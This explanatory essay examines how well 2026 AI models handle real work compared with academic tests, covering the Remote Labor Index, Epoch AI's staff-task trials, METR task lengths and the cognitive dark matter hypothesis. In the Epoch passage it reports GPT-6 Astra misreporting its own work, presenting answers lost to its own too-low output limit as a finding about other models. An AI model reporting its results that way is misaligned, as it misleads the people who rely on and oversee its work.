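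Epoch AI rates the *Remote Labor Index* "Not enough info", meaning it can't yet call the benchmark sound or flawed. The benchmark's projects exclude work that involves talking to the client or being part of a team, so an agent could score 100% and still be worse than people at tutoring or project management.

The human standard is also very high because each project is judged against the work of a specialist in that field. No one person could design a ring, mix a soundtrack and draw up a floor plan to a professional standard, and an ordinary educated adult might complete very few of the projects. So although Fable 5.2 fails most of them, its score of 41.3% doesn't mean it would do worse than an educated adult.

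### Academic scores beside project scores

Models' scores on hard academic tests rose over the same period. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 8% in early 2025, according to the paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced the test. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% in 2026, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions.

| Model | Remote Labor Index (%) | Academic result |
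|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7 | Full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' framework |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 | 53% on Humanity's Last Exam |
| GPT-6 Astra | about 21 | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3 | 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, according to Anthropic |

Newer models do better on both kinds of test, so release date alone could explain a correlation between them. A better comparison uses models of about the same age. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2026. The two models also have about the same score on the Remote Labor Index. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, but this result is what one would expect if an average over many tests predicted which models are better at projects.

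Predicting how many projects a model will complete is much harder. From GPT-5 to Fable 5, the Epoch index score rose by about 12 points and the number of completed projects rose ninefold. Nobody in 2025 could have worked out the ninefold rise from the 12-point one, because it depended on how close the failed projects already were to being acceptable.

Tests made of real work can also give very different figures. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote the 1,320 tasks in OpenAI's GDPval and graded the results without knowing who had done the work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model in 2025 matched or beat the human expert on just under half of the tasks. That same year, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Much of the difference probably comes from the size and type of the tasks. GDPval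 tasks are shorter, and many involve writing or web research, which suit language models. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index may need a 3D model, matching images and a set of measurements, and one bad part can make the client reject everything.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

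Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so this is the clearest case so far of an AI system working above the level of the best people. It also rules out the explanation that agents fail at freelance projects because AI can't keep a very long piece of work consistent. Lean would have rejected the proof if its 17 million lines had contained a single invalid step.

But Lean checks each step of a model's proof immediately and reliably, and few jobs provide such feedback. No program can check whether an advertisement for a tree-care company will make viewers trust the company. In the same month as the proof, Fable 5.2 failed almost 59% of the freelance projects. A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis would notice that a video was only 8 seconds long, but a model's success at the proof is weak evidence that it will check the video.

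The proof is also a single success, while the automation rate comes from a fixed set of projects that includes every failure. A fair comparison would require knowing how many other famous problems people had tried to solve with Claude and how often they failed. This does not make the proof less impressive, and a badly drawn floor plan is no reason to doubt it.

### Uneven usefulness at work

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks such as inventing and marketing a new shoe, consultants who used GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 40% higher. Another task was to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer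 on this task than those without it. Both kinds of task looked like normal consulting work, so the consultants could not easily tell where the model's output would be misleading.

Those results come from GPT-4, and a 2026 model might well solve the brand problem. But it is still hard to know where a model is reliable. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, cites a 2025 study in which an AI assistant raised the average productivity of customer-support staff, but the gains varied widely by worker and kind of problem.

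Gans explains with a simple model why average quality can mislead users. Imagine a model's abilities as a bridge. It is firm at the pillars, where the model knows the answer, and sags between them. Half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on long spans, so the average span underfoot is:

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

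If a developer doubles the number of pillars, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. Every span is safer, but the bridge is just as uneven. The argument depends on tasks being spread evenly along the bridge and on the walker being unable to see the pillars. A worker who has learned what a model is good at can stay on the short spans and get much more out of the same model.

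In October 2026 Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored the results by the standards human employees have to meet. According to Mantell and Stewart, the test used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

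Some of the models' work was poor enough that a colleague who submitted it would have to redo it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit too low for them to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

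Hong and colleagues had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Leaving out tasks that AI can already do lowers the score, so the 65% doesn't come from a fair sample of the staff's work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard for employees.

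Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, a much larger workplace, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much of the job it can do alone. The 88% doesn't measure what AI is incapable of, because some of those people were probably deciding what to build, which a company may want its staff to do however capable the model is.

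The failures have become harder to describe as models improve. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work and used Fable 5.2 before its release, calls it "almost" AGI. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He finds the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer mainly because of simple errors or invented facts. The 41.3% result on the freelance projects also fits "almost" under this definition, because it is below half.

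### The cognitive dark matter hypothesis

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) suggests that a model that excels at hard tests may fail at a whole project because it lacks abilities that are nearly invisible in its training data. A finished report or program shows what its author produced, but not when the author noticed a mistake, abandoned a plan or decided to check something. The title compares these abilities, which people must have, to dark matter, which astronomers can't see but infer from its gravity. The paper's list includes metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning and emotional intelligence.

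In their main example, they asked three leading models from late 2025, ten times each, to build a small web app for practising three chess puzzles in which White can win in one move. The models wrote good code for a board with draggable pieces. Most failures came from the puzzles, which often had illegal positions, such as one where Black was already in check on White's turn. In separate sessions, the researchers told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, about the mistakes. It kept inventing positions by hand, although the program already included a chess library that could have checked them. A novice programmer might have struggled to build the board but would have tried out the puzzles.

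Mineault and colleagues also argue that developers seldom test for these abilities. They took the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when launching three models in late 2025, and used GPT-5.2 to classify each by the most demanding ability it involved. Almost all tested abilities at which AI has already made partial progress, such as planning and logical reasoning. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which models have since nearly mastered, and a customer service test. This supports the claim for the benchmarks developers reported in 2025, though other researchers have since built tests of metacognition.

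The rest of the evidence concerns long tasks. If a task has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of finishing without an error is:

pⁿ

If each step of a task has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 37%. With a 99.9% chance per step, it is 90%. This calculation assumes that any error makes the whole task fail, so a worker who notices and repairs mistakes will do better on long tasks than it predicts.

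Mineault and colleagues looked for signs of such recovery in data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete. They compared the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with the length at which it succeeds half the time. If every minute carries the same risk of a fatal error, the ratio of the two lengths is:

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

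The ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and about 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose that a system with constant risk, a recent model and a group of people all succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks. According to the curves that Mineault and colleagues fitted, the system with constant risk would succeed at 11% of ten-hour tasks, the model at 34% and the people at 60%.

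The length of tasks that models complete half the time grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Claude Mythos, but the ratio barely changed. Mineault and colleagues conclude that developers have made errors rarer without giving models the human ability to recover from them.

The human curve pools many people, which weakens the evidence that people recover from mistakes better than models do. For example, a group could contain one half who never fail and another half who succeed at 60% of one-hour tasks, with the same risk of failure in each hour. The group would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks and about 50% of ten-hour tasks, even though nobody in it recovers from mistakes. Its curve would flatten because the weaker half fail early, leaving only the people who never fail. To show that people recover better than models do, researchers would need curves for individual people, or records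 of mistakes that people made and repaired.

### Simpler explanations

Accumulating errors alone might explain failures in long programming tasks, but they explain the freelance results less well. The Center for AI Safety found that agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken the professional longer. However, human hours are only a rough guide to the number of steps an agent needs. A model may take a few minutes to make digital art that would take a person all day, but models still can't transcribe music that a skilled listener writes down quickly.

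Missing tools explain some of the failures, but adding tools doesn't always help. In 2025, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and only 0.8% when it could also see and operate a desktop. Mazeika and colleagues take this as a sign that models couldn't yet make full use of graphical programs.

Poor vision and hearing can also look like poor metacognition. Many agents failed to find and fix their own mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking the work means looking at it or trying it out. In some sets of images, for example, the same house changed appearance from one view to the next. An agent that can't see the change will submit the images however carefully it checks them. The chess puzzles are better evidence for the dark matter hypothesis because Claude Code could have checked each position without needing to see anything,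 but didn't.

There is more direct evidence that models misjudge themselves. Margondai and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which models mostly stated 80% to 100% confidence whether or not they were right. The Center for AI Safety found that agents doing freelance projects overrated their own work. It therefore added a second agent, which improved the results by comparing the files with the brief and sending the work back until it passed or the money ran out.

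The critic's success supports Mineault and colleagues' diagnosis but casts doubt on their remedy. They propose training models on records of people's spoken thoughts, eye movements and brain activity, starting with about 500 hours of data. But the critic was also an AI agent, so current models can already find some of the mistakes the first agent missed. The first agent missed those mistakes because it didn't routinely check its work, and a developer can add that checking with software or ordinary training.

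The Center for AI Safety hasn't published how much of the improvement came from the critic and how much from the extra time, money and programs. Running one model on the same projects with each of these added separately would show which mattered most. If the critic helped with written reports but not with floor plans, poor vision would be the more likely cause of the failures in architecture. If it helped equally with both, the dark matter hypothesis would be much better supported than it is by the chess app.
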